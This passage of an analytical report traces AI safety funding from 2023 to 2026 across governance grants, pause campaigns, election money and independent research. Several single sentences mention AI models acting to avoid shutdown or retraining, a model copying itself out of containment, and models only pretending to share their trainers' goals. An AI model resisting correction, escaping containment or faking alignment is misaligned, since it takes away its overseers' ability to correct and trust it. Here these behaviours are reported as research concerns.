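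A run of 24 grants that Open Philanthropy listed around early 2025, totaling $27.9 million, gives a rough idea of the mix. Seven are plainly for governance or advocacy, and they total $12.5 million, or 45 percent. Berger also counts tracking AI trends as governance work. Including the main grants for that, to Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises the share to 72 percent, so figures for governance funding are unclear without an explanation of what they include.

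These records suggest that governance money reached more organisations after 2022, but they are weaker evidence that the total grew. RAND and Horizon together received $27.8 million in 2023, less than CSET received in an average year before 2022. Berger wrote that spending on catastrophic risks as a whole had not increased much in 2023, when Open Philanthropy was mostly hiring. That spending had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff recommending the grants only doubled. Much of the growth happened before ChatGPT was released, and before most of the public argument about whether effective altruists had sped AI up.

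### From a grant to a rule

Before a governance grant can limit what a company may do, the people it funds have to study a problem and write proposals, officials or legislators have to turn one of those proposals into a rule, and somebody has to enforce it. The limit lasts only if later governments keep the rule.

In 2023, GovAI surveyed experts from companies, universities and campaign groups about what AI developers should do to manage risks, and found wide agreement on many measures. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023*, the results circulated widely among policymakers in the European Union and Britain.

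The RAND grant had more influence on policy. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, had founded CSET and then worked in the Biden White House until June 2022. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy, gave a Senate subcommittee six policy recommendations. The next month, according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed an executive action expected the following week. Biden signed the order on 30 October, and Cruz found all six of Alstott's recommendations in it.

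The order required companies developing certain powerful general-purpose models to report to the government on their training and share safety test results. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write safety standards. The reporting rules were binding, but they did not require companies to slow down. Reporting might have given officials earlier warning of a dangerous system, but it would have added little time to prepare.

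The extent of RAND's influence on the order is disputed. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the section with the reporting duties. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz had a reason to emphasise RAND's role because he was presenting the order as part of a plan to censor Americans, while RAND had a reason to play it down. Neither account shows what the White House would have written without RAND, or how much of the work Open Philanthropy's money paid for.

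The rule did not last long. In April 2024 RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order, and recommended that Congress consider a more permanent law. Congress did not pass one, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. In May 2026 Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* described the administration as close to reversing itself. RAND's work may have helped keep Biden's ideas available, but AI had changed so much by then that officials could easily have arrived at them on their own.

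The effects of training programmes can outlast any one order, because the people they train stay. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* found that every fellow who had completed the programme so far had remained in policy or public service. GovAI's results are more mixed. It had a record 74 fellows in 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went that year. A policy specialist at DeepMind might make the company more careful or help it argue against regulation.

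### The dispute over funded staff in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him write AI legislation, and each had a funded fellow working on AI or a related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans to license AI developers, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government.

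Critics thought the fellows were steering Congress toward distant dangers and away from immediate rules that would restrain technology companies. They also saw a conflict of interest, because the money came from people with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was placing its own staff where they might write the laws governing it. Cruz made a similar accusation from the right in 2024, arguing that large AI companies were using such fellows to hold back competitors.

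Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that it does not select fellows for their opinions, and that the host offices decide what fellows work on. It had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and a few had published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

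Open Philanthropy replied in Berger's March 2024 review. He welcomed hard questions about incentives, including Open Philanthropy's, and wanted more funders to join the field. He also pointed out that its grantees often contradicted each other. It had funded a group whose paper found that language models could help untrained people create dangerous pathogens, as well as RAND, which reported that current models did not increase the risk of a biological attack. Researchers at CSET supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another grantee, opposed them.

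Berger's examples are good evidence that Open Philanthropy was not paying researchers to reach particular conclusions. They do less to answer the complaint about Congress's attention, since researchers who disagree about whether AI could help make a pathogen are all still studying pathogens. They also don't address the financial tie. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but Dustin Moskovitz had owned Anthropic shares since 2021, and his foundation was paying for staff in offices that would help write rules for Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved the shares to a charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

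The critics also tended to overlook differences in the policies the leading companies wanted. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the Biden administration's limits on chip exports, while OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that American companies were not short of advanced chips. Benjamin Buchanan, who had worked at CSET, helped design those limits. He said that he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Georgetown University kept paying his salary while he worked at the White House, but the government reimbursed it, so the donors did not pay him in the way they paid Horizon's fellows.

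The sums were modest by Washington standards. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, almost six times what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023. But money spent on staff may buy more influence than the same amount spent on lobbying, because a senator's own adviser already has the access that a lobbyist has to work for.

This dispute overlaps only partly with the acceleration critique. Politico's sources objected to whom the money might serve, not to the speed of AI. A strict licensing law could easily both slow AI down and protect the companies large enough to comply with it. A funder who supported such a law would be doing what many acceleration critics wanted, but the press critics would see that support as proof that they were right.

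### An open call and a team in Washington

In 2024 Open Philanthropy's governance team published its first request for proposals, which covered six subject areas. Until then it had relied more on finding projects itself. Coefficient Giving's later *Request for Proposals* invited applications from anywhere for work on policy, law, international coordination, strategic analysis and technical methods of governance. Typical grants were $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Applicants began with a form that was meant to take less than an hour, and the deadline was in January 2026. Coefficient Giving then paused the call, partly because it wanted staff to spend more time developing their own projects.

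The call opened as politicians were losing interest in AI safety policy. Berger wrote that there was less appetite for it in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required risk assessments, the Senate's discussions produced no meaningful law, and opponents of safety regulation formed an organised lobby. Berger had not expected so much opposition, and wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped in ways they could have avoided. He was more hopeful about technical research, for which Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million that year. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the figure as $46 million.

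Coefficient Giving continued its policy work in Washington. In July 2026 it announced that Caleb Watney had joined as its first managing director of public policy (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy supported from early on. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the governance programme, helped recruit him and is handing over US policy while keeping international work. Coefficient Giving also advertised for grantmakers and a chief of staff in Washington to join Watney's team.

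Watney would be a surprising choice for a funder whose main worry was having sped up technology. The Institute for Progress aims to speed up science, technology and industry, and he also oversees Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund. These roles are compatible with caution about AI, since many people want both that and faster progress in housing or medicine. But the announcement explains the hire by citing Watney's knowledge of policy, his ability to spot promising projects, and the need for institutions that can handle AI.

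### The reasons Open Philanthropy gave

Berger's three annual reviews, published in 2023, 2024 and 2025, are the fullest public explanation of how Open Philanthropy's spending changed. In the first, he wrote that its programmes on long-term risks had matured enough to use more money, just as falling assets made it harder to fund everything. In the second, he also pointed to the gap left by FTX, new opportunities in policy, and his growing belief that AI would transform society. In the third, he also cited early evidence that models sometimes act strategically to avoid being shut down or retrained, and the possibility that transformative AI was closer than he had thought.

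None of the three cites the acceleration critique as a reason. Berger never wrote that Open Philanthropy had sped up AI or that it was funding governance to make up for doing so.

He admitted to other mistakes, which makes the omission more telling. In 2024 he regretted not objecting to a grant that bought Wytham Abbey, a grand events venue near Oxford that came to symbolise hypocrisy in effective altruism. He also thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to act on lead poisoning and to hire staff to work on catastrophic risks. He did not include the grant to OpenAI among these lessons, and he left it out of his accounts of Open Philanthropy's early work on AI.

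The silence may have other explanations. The reviews mostly deal with how to divide money between broad areas, and contain little about why one kind of AI work should get more than another. Berger may have preferred not to reopen a decision that his friend and co-founder Holden Karnofsky had defended in public. He also does not speak for the donors, who he wrote in 2024 were more involved in the work than before. But Moskovitz, commenting on the OpenAI grant, said he hoped it had slowed AI down, and gave no sign that he had accepted the critique either.

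Some of what Open Philanthropy's staff did in 2023 would have pleased the critics anyway, because it was meant to limit what AI companies could do. Karnofsky took leave in March to work on standards that could stop companies from releasing dangerous systems. Soon afterwards, Open Philanthropy's newsletter published Muehlhauser's list of twelve tentative policy ideas for reducing the risk. Yet when Berger looked back in 2025 on Open Philanthropy's work on AI, he regretted that it had spent too slowly on technical safety research.

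## 2023 to 2026: Who pays for pause campaigns and advocacy

Before 2023, few people working on AI safety publicly argued for slowing AI down. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, challenged this in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published in December 2022, about three weeks after ChatGPT came out. Many of her colleagues thought slowing AI was hopeless or extreme, but Grace argued that societies often hold back potentially profitable technologies, such as human cloning and geoengineering. She also doubted that companies and countries were trapped in a race, because a competitor who understands the danger has little reason to race if the winner's AI would probably kill everyone.

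In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round two years earlier. No frontier company paused, but protest groups soon formed to demand a pause.

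Pause campaigns are the best place to look for a change of mind among funders, because donors have little reason to fund one unless they want advanced AI to arrive later. The acceleration critique accuses earlier donors of making it arrive sooner. Governance grants are harder to interpret, since they may come from donors who think AI is moving too fast or from donors who are content with the pace and want better rules.

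Refusing to pay for a pause campaign is weak evidence that a donor has no regrets about speeding AI up, because a donor can have those regrets and still doubt that protests will slow it down. Anyone who accepts Paul Christiano's argument about a hardware overhang would also worry that a six-month pause might end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

### What the pause groups live on

PauseAI has been a Dutch foundation since February 2024, and its tax status lets donors deduct their gifts. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who spent a decade organising effective altruist groups before leaving the movement. PauseAI US wants a global treaty against building AI that matches or exceeds human abilities until people know how to keep it safe. It has three staff and more than fifteen local groups, whose members lobby their representatives.

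Around the end of 2025, Elmore put PauseAI US's annual budget at $440,000, roughly the same as the year before, and hoped to raise $1 million in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US*, a grant notice from May 2026, lists $200,000, a fifth of her target, for raising public awareness and building community engagement.

Raising money from the effective altruism movement had taken Elmore a lot of work. The Effective Altruism Forum holds a yearly donation election, in which users vote on how to divide a pot of money. PauseAI US ranked well in one of these elections but finished just outside the places that received money. Elmore had spent a lot of time answering voters' questions, and some people who read her answers donated separately. She thought the effort had been worth it financially, but perhaps not compared with what else she could have done.

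The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes mostly from Tallinn, disappointed her group, PauseAI US, at least once. By April 2025 the group was appealing for donations under the heading "SFF main round did us dirty!", according to the project list on the *Connor Axiotes* page of Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects. The heading does not explain why SFF's evaluators decided as they did.

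Governance groups were receiving much more at the time. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy granted $3.4 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, almost eight times PauseAI US's annual budget. Its $5.4 million grant for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative was about twelve times that budget. Either grant may have covered several years, but even a third of the smaller one would have covered PauseAI US's annual budget more than twice. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 donations to AI safety at $409 million, about a thousand times PauseAI US's annual budget.

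Advocacy as a whole receives more money than pause campaigns alone, but nobody knows how much. In 2025 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, estimated that donors and institutions spent about $800 million a year on AI safety, of which 2.5 percent, or $20 million, went to direct advocacy. The estimate allowed for a total between $400 million and $2 billion and an advocacy share between 1 and 15 percent, partly because funders do not publish all their political grants. Advocacy could therefore have received from $4 million to $300 million. If the $20 million estimate is right, PauseAI US accounted for about 2 percent of the spending on advocacy.

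FLI campaigns for restrictions on AI and pays other groups to do the same. Besides PauseAI US, it has funded Encode, which campaigns for AI laws in Congress and the states. Vitalik Buterin's gift in 2021 left FLI with little need for other donors. Before then, Open Philanthropy had given it small amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists $100,000 in 2017, $250,000 in 2018, $100,000 in 2019 and $176,000 in 2020, and no later grant. The grants ended about three years before FLI's pause letter appeared, so the letter was not the reason they stopped.

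### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked Congress for regulation short of a pause. It drafted a law that would have required developers of powerful models to get a licence, had independent auditors evaluate the models, and given the government emergency powers. CAIP closed in 2025, after about two years, because it could not raise enough money.

Its staff held 406 meetings with congressional staffers in that time, or about four a week. CAIP's executive director estimated that the average staffer could spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, so an advocate had to persuade people to consider an idea before arguing for it. Three offices accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, including one that gave a safety office wider powers. CAIP also wrote narrower model laws on cybersecurity and on protecting whistleblowers. The former employee admitted that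 nobody really knew how much the work had achieved, since it was mostly meant to build relationships that would be useful later.

SFF funded CAIP more than once, but the other major funders did not give enough to save it. CAIP had hired too quickly and put people in roles that didn't suit them, and two members of the founding team had left early after disagreements over direction. Several people who knew the funders told the former employee that these problems had put donors off more than any general dislike of advocacy had, and the former employee came to give the problems more weight. None of these people thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

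Some funders were also wary of advocacy in general because they thought one group's meetings would use up the limited time congressional offices had for AI safety, leaving less for a better group. The former employee doubted this, because a politician who attends one event often becomes more interested in the next. Representative Bill Foster, for example, came to CAIP's demonstration of AI risks and later attended other events on the subject.

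The worry that a campaign might backfire was harder to dismiss. Unsuccessful research usually wastes only money, but a clumsy campaign can turn AI safety into a partisan cause or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. However, politicians were going to fight about AI anyway, so the alternative to campaigning is a debate in which companies lobby and safety groups mostly don't.

American law discourages lobbying grants too. Donors cannot deduct gifts to 501(c)(4) organisations, the tax-code category for groups organised mainly for advocacy. An ordinary charity can lose its tax status if it lobbies too much, and many foundations and company matching schemes cannot give to 501(c)(4) groups. The former employee estimated that this closed off about 38 percent of American giving. Good Ventures can still fund advocacy despite these limits, and it made a large contribution to Americans for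 Responsible Innovation, another lobbying group.

CAIP's failure is therefore weak evidence of whether funders wanted to protect AI companies. Its proposal would have placed heavy duties on those companies, and most funders declined to give CAIP the money to continue. But the former employee found no public sign that the Long-Term Future Fund had ever funded a 501(c)(4) group, and Founders Pledge did not fund such groups. Since other funders were also cautious, Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic cannot fully explain the caution.

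SFF was an exception. In 2024 it assigned roughly $1.6 million, about 8 percent of that year's main round, to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. That is a larger share for one advocacy group than all advocacy groups together seem to have received of the field's total funding.

### Elmore's charge and Muehlhauser's account

Elmore says that in 2023 she asked Open Philanthropy to look into a pause, both as a policy and as something to campaign for, and that its staff gave her nonsensical reasons for refusing. She now believes they lied to her because they were serving Anthropic's interests. She has cited no document or witness as evidence of this motive, but her suspicion is understandable given Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president and Dustin Moskovitz's shares in the company.

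More generally, she argues that effective altruists assume AI safety requires good relations with AI companies, so they reject a pause mainly because supporting one would damage their access and reputation. She thinks they misunderstand what a campaign is for, since public support for a pause makes weaker laws easier to pass even if nobody signs a treaty. She also says effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then used the low turnout as proof that protesting didn't work. If so, some of the evidence against her group resulted from their refusal to support it.

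About a year before Elmore made her charge public, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's governance programme, had responded to rumours about his team's grants in general. He wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of what it saw, and that most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong. He said the staff often thought a project was good but better suited to another funder, or had other priorities that quarter.

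He wrote that the team's staff were very uncertain how large the risk from AI was, when it might arrive and what would reduce it, so most of their money had gone to training people and to basic research rather than to campaigns for specific measures. Someone that uncertain could reasonably hold back from supporting a pause, which is a very specific measure.

Muehlhauser thought the AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, that governments should regulate them substantially, and that his grantees criticised them too seldom. He added that organisations funded through his team regularly proposed policies that nearly every frontier company opposed. A colleague later collected examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies, though another participant in the discussion questioned whether one person on the list had ever been a grantee. Criticism harms a company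 much less than a halt to its main work would, so these examples don't really test Elmore's charge.

Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, so Muehlhauser's team offered such projects to other donors it advised. He also said that some organisations would rather take money from people with no links to AI companies. One commenter estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, and that projects Good Ventures refused would therefore usually go unfunded. Muehlhauser disputed this, especially for his own team. The commenter also guessed that criticising Moskovitz in public could lower a group's chances of funding.

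Elmore's suspicion could be right even if staff honestly believed that a pause campaign was a poor use of money. A reader of the former employee's account of CAIP's closure suggested that Open Philanthropy's leaders were sincere, but that people in their position tend to hire staff who share their outlook, including a fairly favourable view of AI companies. The former employee thought some major players in the field simply believed that the companies could behave responsibly and that pressing for laws might be premature.

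### What would tell the explanations apart

Open Philanthropy's internal messages from 2023 could settle whether anyone lied. If staff wrote that a pause would hurt Anthropic but gave Elmore a different reason, she is right. She is wrong about the lie if they wrote that her group was too new, or that protests would annoy the officials their grantees were trying to advise. But the messages would not show an unconscious bias.

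To detect that kind of bias, one would have to compare funding decisions about many groups. A funder protecting Anthropic would reject even well-run, quiet organisations if their proposals would badly hurt Anthropic, and would support noisy campaigns for laws Anthropic favours. A funder with doubts specifically about Elmore's group would pay for a pause campaign led by experienced lobbyists. A funder held back by tax law would pay for such a group's research and public education, but not its lobbying.

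If funders feared political backlash, they should have become more careful after Politico reported on funded staff in Congress in October 2023. That caution would have applied to any work that drew attention, whichever companies it helped or hurt. The fear was reasonable. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a piece in the student newspaper the Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. A large grant to a protest group would have helped anyone making that case.

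Doubts about the groups are harder to separate from dislike of their message. Elmore writes angrily about effective altruists, and some of them replied that she was driving away people who mostly agreed with her. Another reader thought her anger attracted people who were tired of the movement's manners. People also confuse the groups with one another. One critic blamed PauseAI for disrupting a talk, then learned that Stop AI had done it. Elmore said she had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they favoured illegal and disruptive tactics. A funder who cares about its reputation might avoid all of these groups without distinguishing between them.

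Tallinn is the best evidence against a simple financial explanation. He has owned Anthropic shares since 2021, yet he signed the pause letter and supported CAIP. Owning part of an AI company evidently does not stop a donor from funding efforts to restrain it, although Open Philanthropy's leaders had closer personal ties to Anthropic than owning shares alone would give them.

### Tallinn's priorities and the 2026 round

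Tallinn publishes a list of what he wants his money to achieve. According to Manifund, the restrictions on it are certification of data centres, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, committees with a veto, and off-switches. None of these is a pause, but a government would find a pause much easier to enforce if it already certified data centres and could switch systems off. The list also includes constructive uses of AI, such as healthcare and tools that improve human thinking, so he is not trying to stop the technology altogether.

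Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million toward a prize for frontier AI companies that begin inspecting one another. The inspections would look for security risks before a model's release, such as leaks from a laboratory or a model copying itself out of the isolated system meant to contain it. He would add up to $5 million more if other donors contributed.

In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round. The round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants, of which Tallinn was to pay $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The 2025 round, which Tallinn funded alone, came to $34.33 million, so the growth in 2026 came entirely from Moskovitz's money.

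The 2026 round was also far larger than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had forecast, but SFF's forecasts are usually low. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists estimated and actual totals for ten main rounds between 2019 and 2024. Seven exceeded their estimates and none fell short. The first round of 2023 distributed $21 million, against an expected $10 million. The surprise in 2026 was how the money was divided among the round's three tracks.

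| Part of the round | SFF's estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10 million to $20 million | $13.49 million |
| Freedom Track | $2 million to $4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track | $2 million to $4 million | $8.02 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | $10.40 million |
| Total | $14 million to $28 million | $63.13 million |

Half of the money went through the Freedom Track, nearly eight times the maximum that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected. A track is a panel of evaluators, so this does not necessarily mean a large shift toward protecting civil liberties. SFF told applicants that every track would consider every eligible application. The Main Track was to support freedom, fairness and many other values, while each of the two smaller tracks concentrated on one of them. The Freedom Track could therefore recommend a technical research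 group or a lobbying group if its members thought the work would help keep people free. The last part of the total came through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which appears to be a computed average of the human evaluators' judgments.

The funders decide how much to rely on each evaluator, so the figure is most likely high because Tallinn, Moskovitz or both trusted the Freedom panel more than SFF had expected. The totals don't show which. They also don't separate advocacy from research, so they don't show that the funders supported a pause.

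Some evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) want AI development to stop. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares among the six people on that year's Main Track. Both help lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which calls for an international agreement to halt work on superhuman AI. Soares is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, as is his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Moskovitz contributed about $5 million to Lightcone Commons's first round, and it has since announced that it has decided that round's grants. Moskovitz has therefore put money into two processes whose advisers may favour a pause, whatever Coefficient Giving's own staff recommend.

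This looks like a change in what Moskovitz is willing to pay for, though it doesn't settle the dispute with Elmore. He moved his Anthropic shares to a charity in 2025 and joined Tallinn in 2026. One would expect that order if the shares had made him reluctant to fund restrictions on AI, but he might also have joined because he had more to give away, wanted a second opinion on his grants, or had grown more worried about AI.

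### Complaints about the round

Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that organises SFF's rounds, wrote in September 2026 that the round's process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators". The company had also declined to handle some applications that the evaluators wanted to fund, before Tallinn or Moskovitz had a say in them.

The company said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, and would not recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Few donors would object to the rule on violence, but the rule on inflaming discussion could exclude a lot of protest, since campaigners usually try to make people angry or frightened enough to act. Depending on who applies it, this second rule could make pause campaigns hard to fund even at SFF.

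SFF asked a panel of nine outside organisations to review 30 to 35 proposals that people disagreed about, some thinking they might do more harm than good, and to answer yes, no or no opinion on each. The disputed proposals were equal in number to more than a quarter of the final list of grants, though some may not have been funded. The four panel members SFF has named include the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank. SFF later said the panel had only ever been advisory, and that earlier messages had wrongly described it as able to approve or veto grants.

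SFF published its recommendations on 30 September 2026. Three days later it withdrew the one for John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, over public statements it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". He had already received an earlier grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. By mid-October the round's total had fallen by about $1.4 million, and SFF warned that details might change again. Because recommendations can change before they are paid, the amount advocacy groups received in 2026 will be clear only once the payments are made.

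### The 2026 elections

Both sides of the argument over AI regulation raised money for the American elections of November 2026. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI laws, said it had raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set up a rival network called Public First to support candidates who favour safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, the network's advocacy arm.

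That donation was about 45 times PauseAI US's annual budget. It is not evidence that effective altruist funders had accepted the acceleration critique, because Anthropic is one of the companies the critique is about and has a commercial interest in which laws pass. Anthropic also kept training more capable models, while Public First wanted safeguards and more openness from AI companies.

Carson is a closer link to effective altruist donors because he also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, the lobbying group that received money from Good Ventures, though a grant to that group is not a contribution to Public First. Wang regards political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups as one coordinated network. Tallinn and FLI openly pay for efforts to restrict AI, and the same few donors fund many organisations. But if effective altruists had been running a single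 campaign for a slowdown, they probably would not have let CAIP close or left the main American pause group with three employees.

American law bars charities and private foundations from taking part in election campaigns, so their grant lists would not show election spending even if their donors cared about it. Moskovitz, Tuna or Coefficient Giving's staff could give in their own names, and federal records would list any gifts they made directly to a candidate or political committee. Advocacy organisations such as Public First Action generally do not have to name their donors, so the public knows about Anthropic's $20 million donation because Anthropic chose to announce it.

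## 2024 to 2026: Research outside the AI companies

Research outside the AI companies gets far more money than pause campaigns or lobbying, and its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has been increasing its giving quickly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

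A large part of these sums goes to field-building, which means training researchers and supporting the groups they work in. The technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page recruiting junior grantmakers for the team. That leaves up to $200 million for security and field-building. Technical research was probably growing faster than the rest, since Coefficient Giving counted only $46 million for it in 2024.

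### What the totals include

Coefficient Giving's public grant list appears to understate its AI giving in 2026, making it look as if that giving had slowed. In autumn 2026, Manifund found 189 grants worth $324.3 million listed under the main AI fund for 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million for 2026. A second fund, for catastrophic risks more broadly, added $85.0 million for 2025 and $46.3 million for 2026. The 2026 entries for both funds total $286.9 million, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August.

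Coefficient Giving adds many grants to the list late, and it seems to change the dates or categories of others. The second fund's total for 2025 fell by $12 million over two weeks in September 2026. Three of the large 2026 grants described in the September post were missing from the list. Manifund's figure of $409 million for 2025 combines the two funds, so it probably covers more kinds of work than Coefficient Giving's $351 million.

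Coefficient Giving's own totals leave out biosecurity, which received $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. They may also leave out much of its governance funding, because policy is not among the three kinds of AI work Coefficient Giving names when describing the totals. They count commitments rather than payments, and some commitments cover two or three years. If Coefficient Giving reaches $1 billion, its commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, but the amount of research done each year will have grown by less.

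### From an open request to very large grants

Early in 2025 Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, published *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research. Grants could pay for anything from credits to use an AI company's models to the founding of a new organisation. The call covered 21 research areas, including how to find hidden flaws planted in a model and how to test whether a model only pretends to share its trainers' goals. Applicants began with a 300-word description of their idea. Open Philanthropy's technical grants had been growing slowly before this, partly because it had too few grantmakers, as Peter Favaloro, one of them, acknowledged.

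By 2026, single grants were larger than that whole request. Coefficient Giving says that most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from that year.

Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines mathematical theory with experiments to find principled reasons for trusting that an AI system is safe. Its founders came mainly from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a smaller research nonprofit. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution had initially set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, and it secured the grant within six weeks of the first conversation.

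Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data and forecasts about AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving and its predecessor had given Epoch AI about $25 million since 2022, according to Epoch AI's list of donors, so the new grant is about 2.7 times that total.

The grant to Resolution was more than five times the $30 million that OpenAI received in 2017, and it went to researchers who had considered joining an AI company but decided against it. This is the clearest sign in the grant record that the funder moved its money away from the companies, though it does not show why.

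### Why the spending grew

Coefficient Giving's post gives two reasons for the increase, neither of which is the acceleration critique. One is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. The post's writer, who runs the AI and biosecurity grantmaking, had come to expect it sooner because of progress in AI capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue, and the writer's daily use of AI.

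The other reason is that Coefficient Giving expects new donors. It doesn't know how much they will give, but it would rather have organisations grow before the money arrives, because they need time to hire and plan. This argument applies to other causes too, and Coefficient Giving was increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare at the same time.

Coefficient Giving considers safety research urgent because of how fast AI is moving now. The post does not assess how the funder's earlier grants affected that speed. A funder that believed it had sped AI up might well act the same way, since having less time before transformative AI makes safety research more urgent regardless of who is to blame.

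The recipients' reasons are a little closer to the critics' concerns. When it launched, Resolution gave two reasons for staying outside the companies. Its researchers can say so more loudly from outside if they find that alignment is harder than people hope, and they think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few ideas, most of them purely experimental. Neither reason is about speed, but both depend on the assumption that people inside a company find it harder to object to what the company is doing.

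### Money for individuals and small groups

While the big organisations grew, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) nearly stopped making grants. According to Manifund's figures, it gave about $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, then $1.2 million in 2025. For 2026, the public database lists $0.69 million, but a separate EA Funds chart shows $1.52 million. When the fund closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, three times what it gave in 2025, so a lack of money can't fully explain the drop.

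*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for the closure, including that other funders had started making many of the same kinds of grants and that the managers had other work that seemed more useful. One manager also wrote that the most exciting grants had often been the hardest to make. Grants to individuals, for-profit companies or projects close to politics created legal work and risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. Over time, this manager had become less willing to consider them.

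About $0.9 million of the remaining money went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which usually makes grants below $150,000. It takes applications at any time and has a full-time head, whereas the LTFF's managers mostly worked on it part-time. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, decided it could not apply its assessment of the old fund to a new team. By the start of November, the new fund had published no grants.

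Most of the other $2.8 million was to go through Lightcone Commons, where nonprofits, companies and individuals can all apply. Funders and evaluators each rank projects in the order they would fund them. When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if two funders with $10 million and $5 million in the round both want a $300,000 project, they pay $200,000 and $100,000. The organisers first expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the opening round, then raised their estimate to about $45 million, several times what the LTFF gave in its best years.

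BlueDot Impact, which began by running courses on AI safety, now makes far more small grants than the LTFF ever did. Nearly all of BlueDot's small grants in the table date from 2026.

| Funder and type of grant | Period | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
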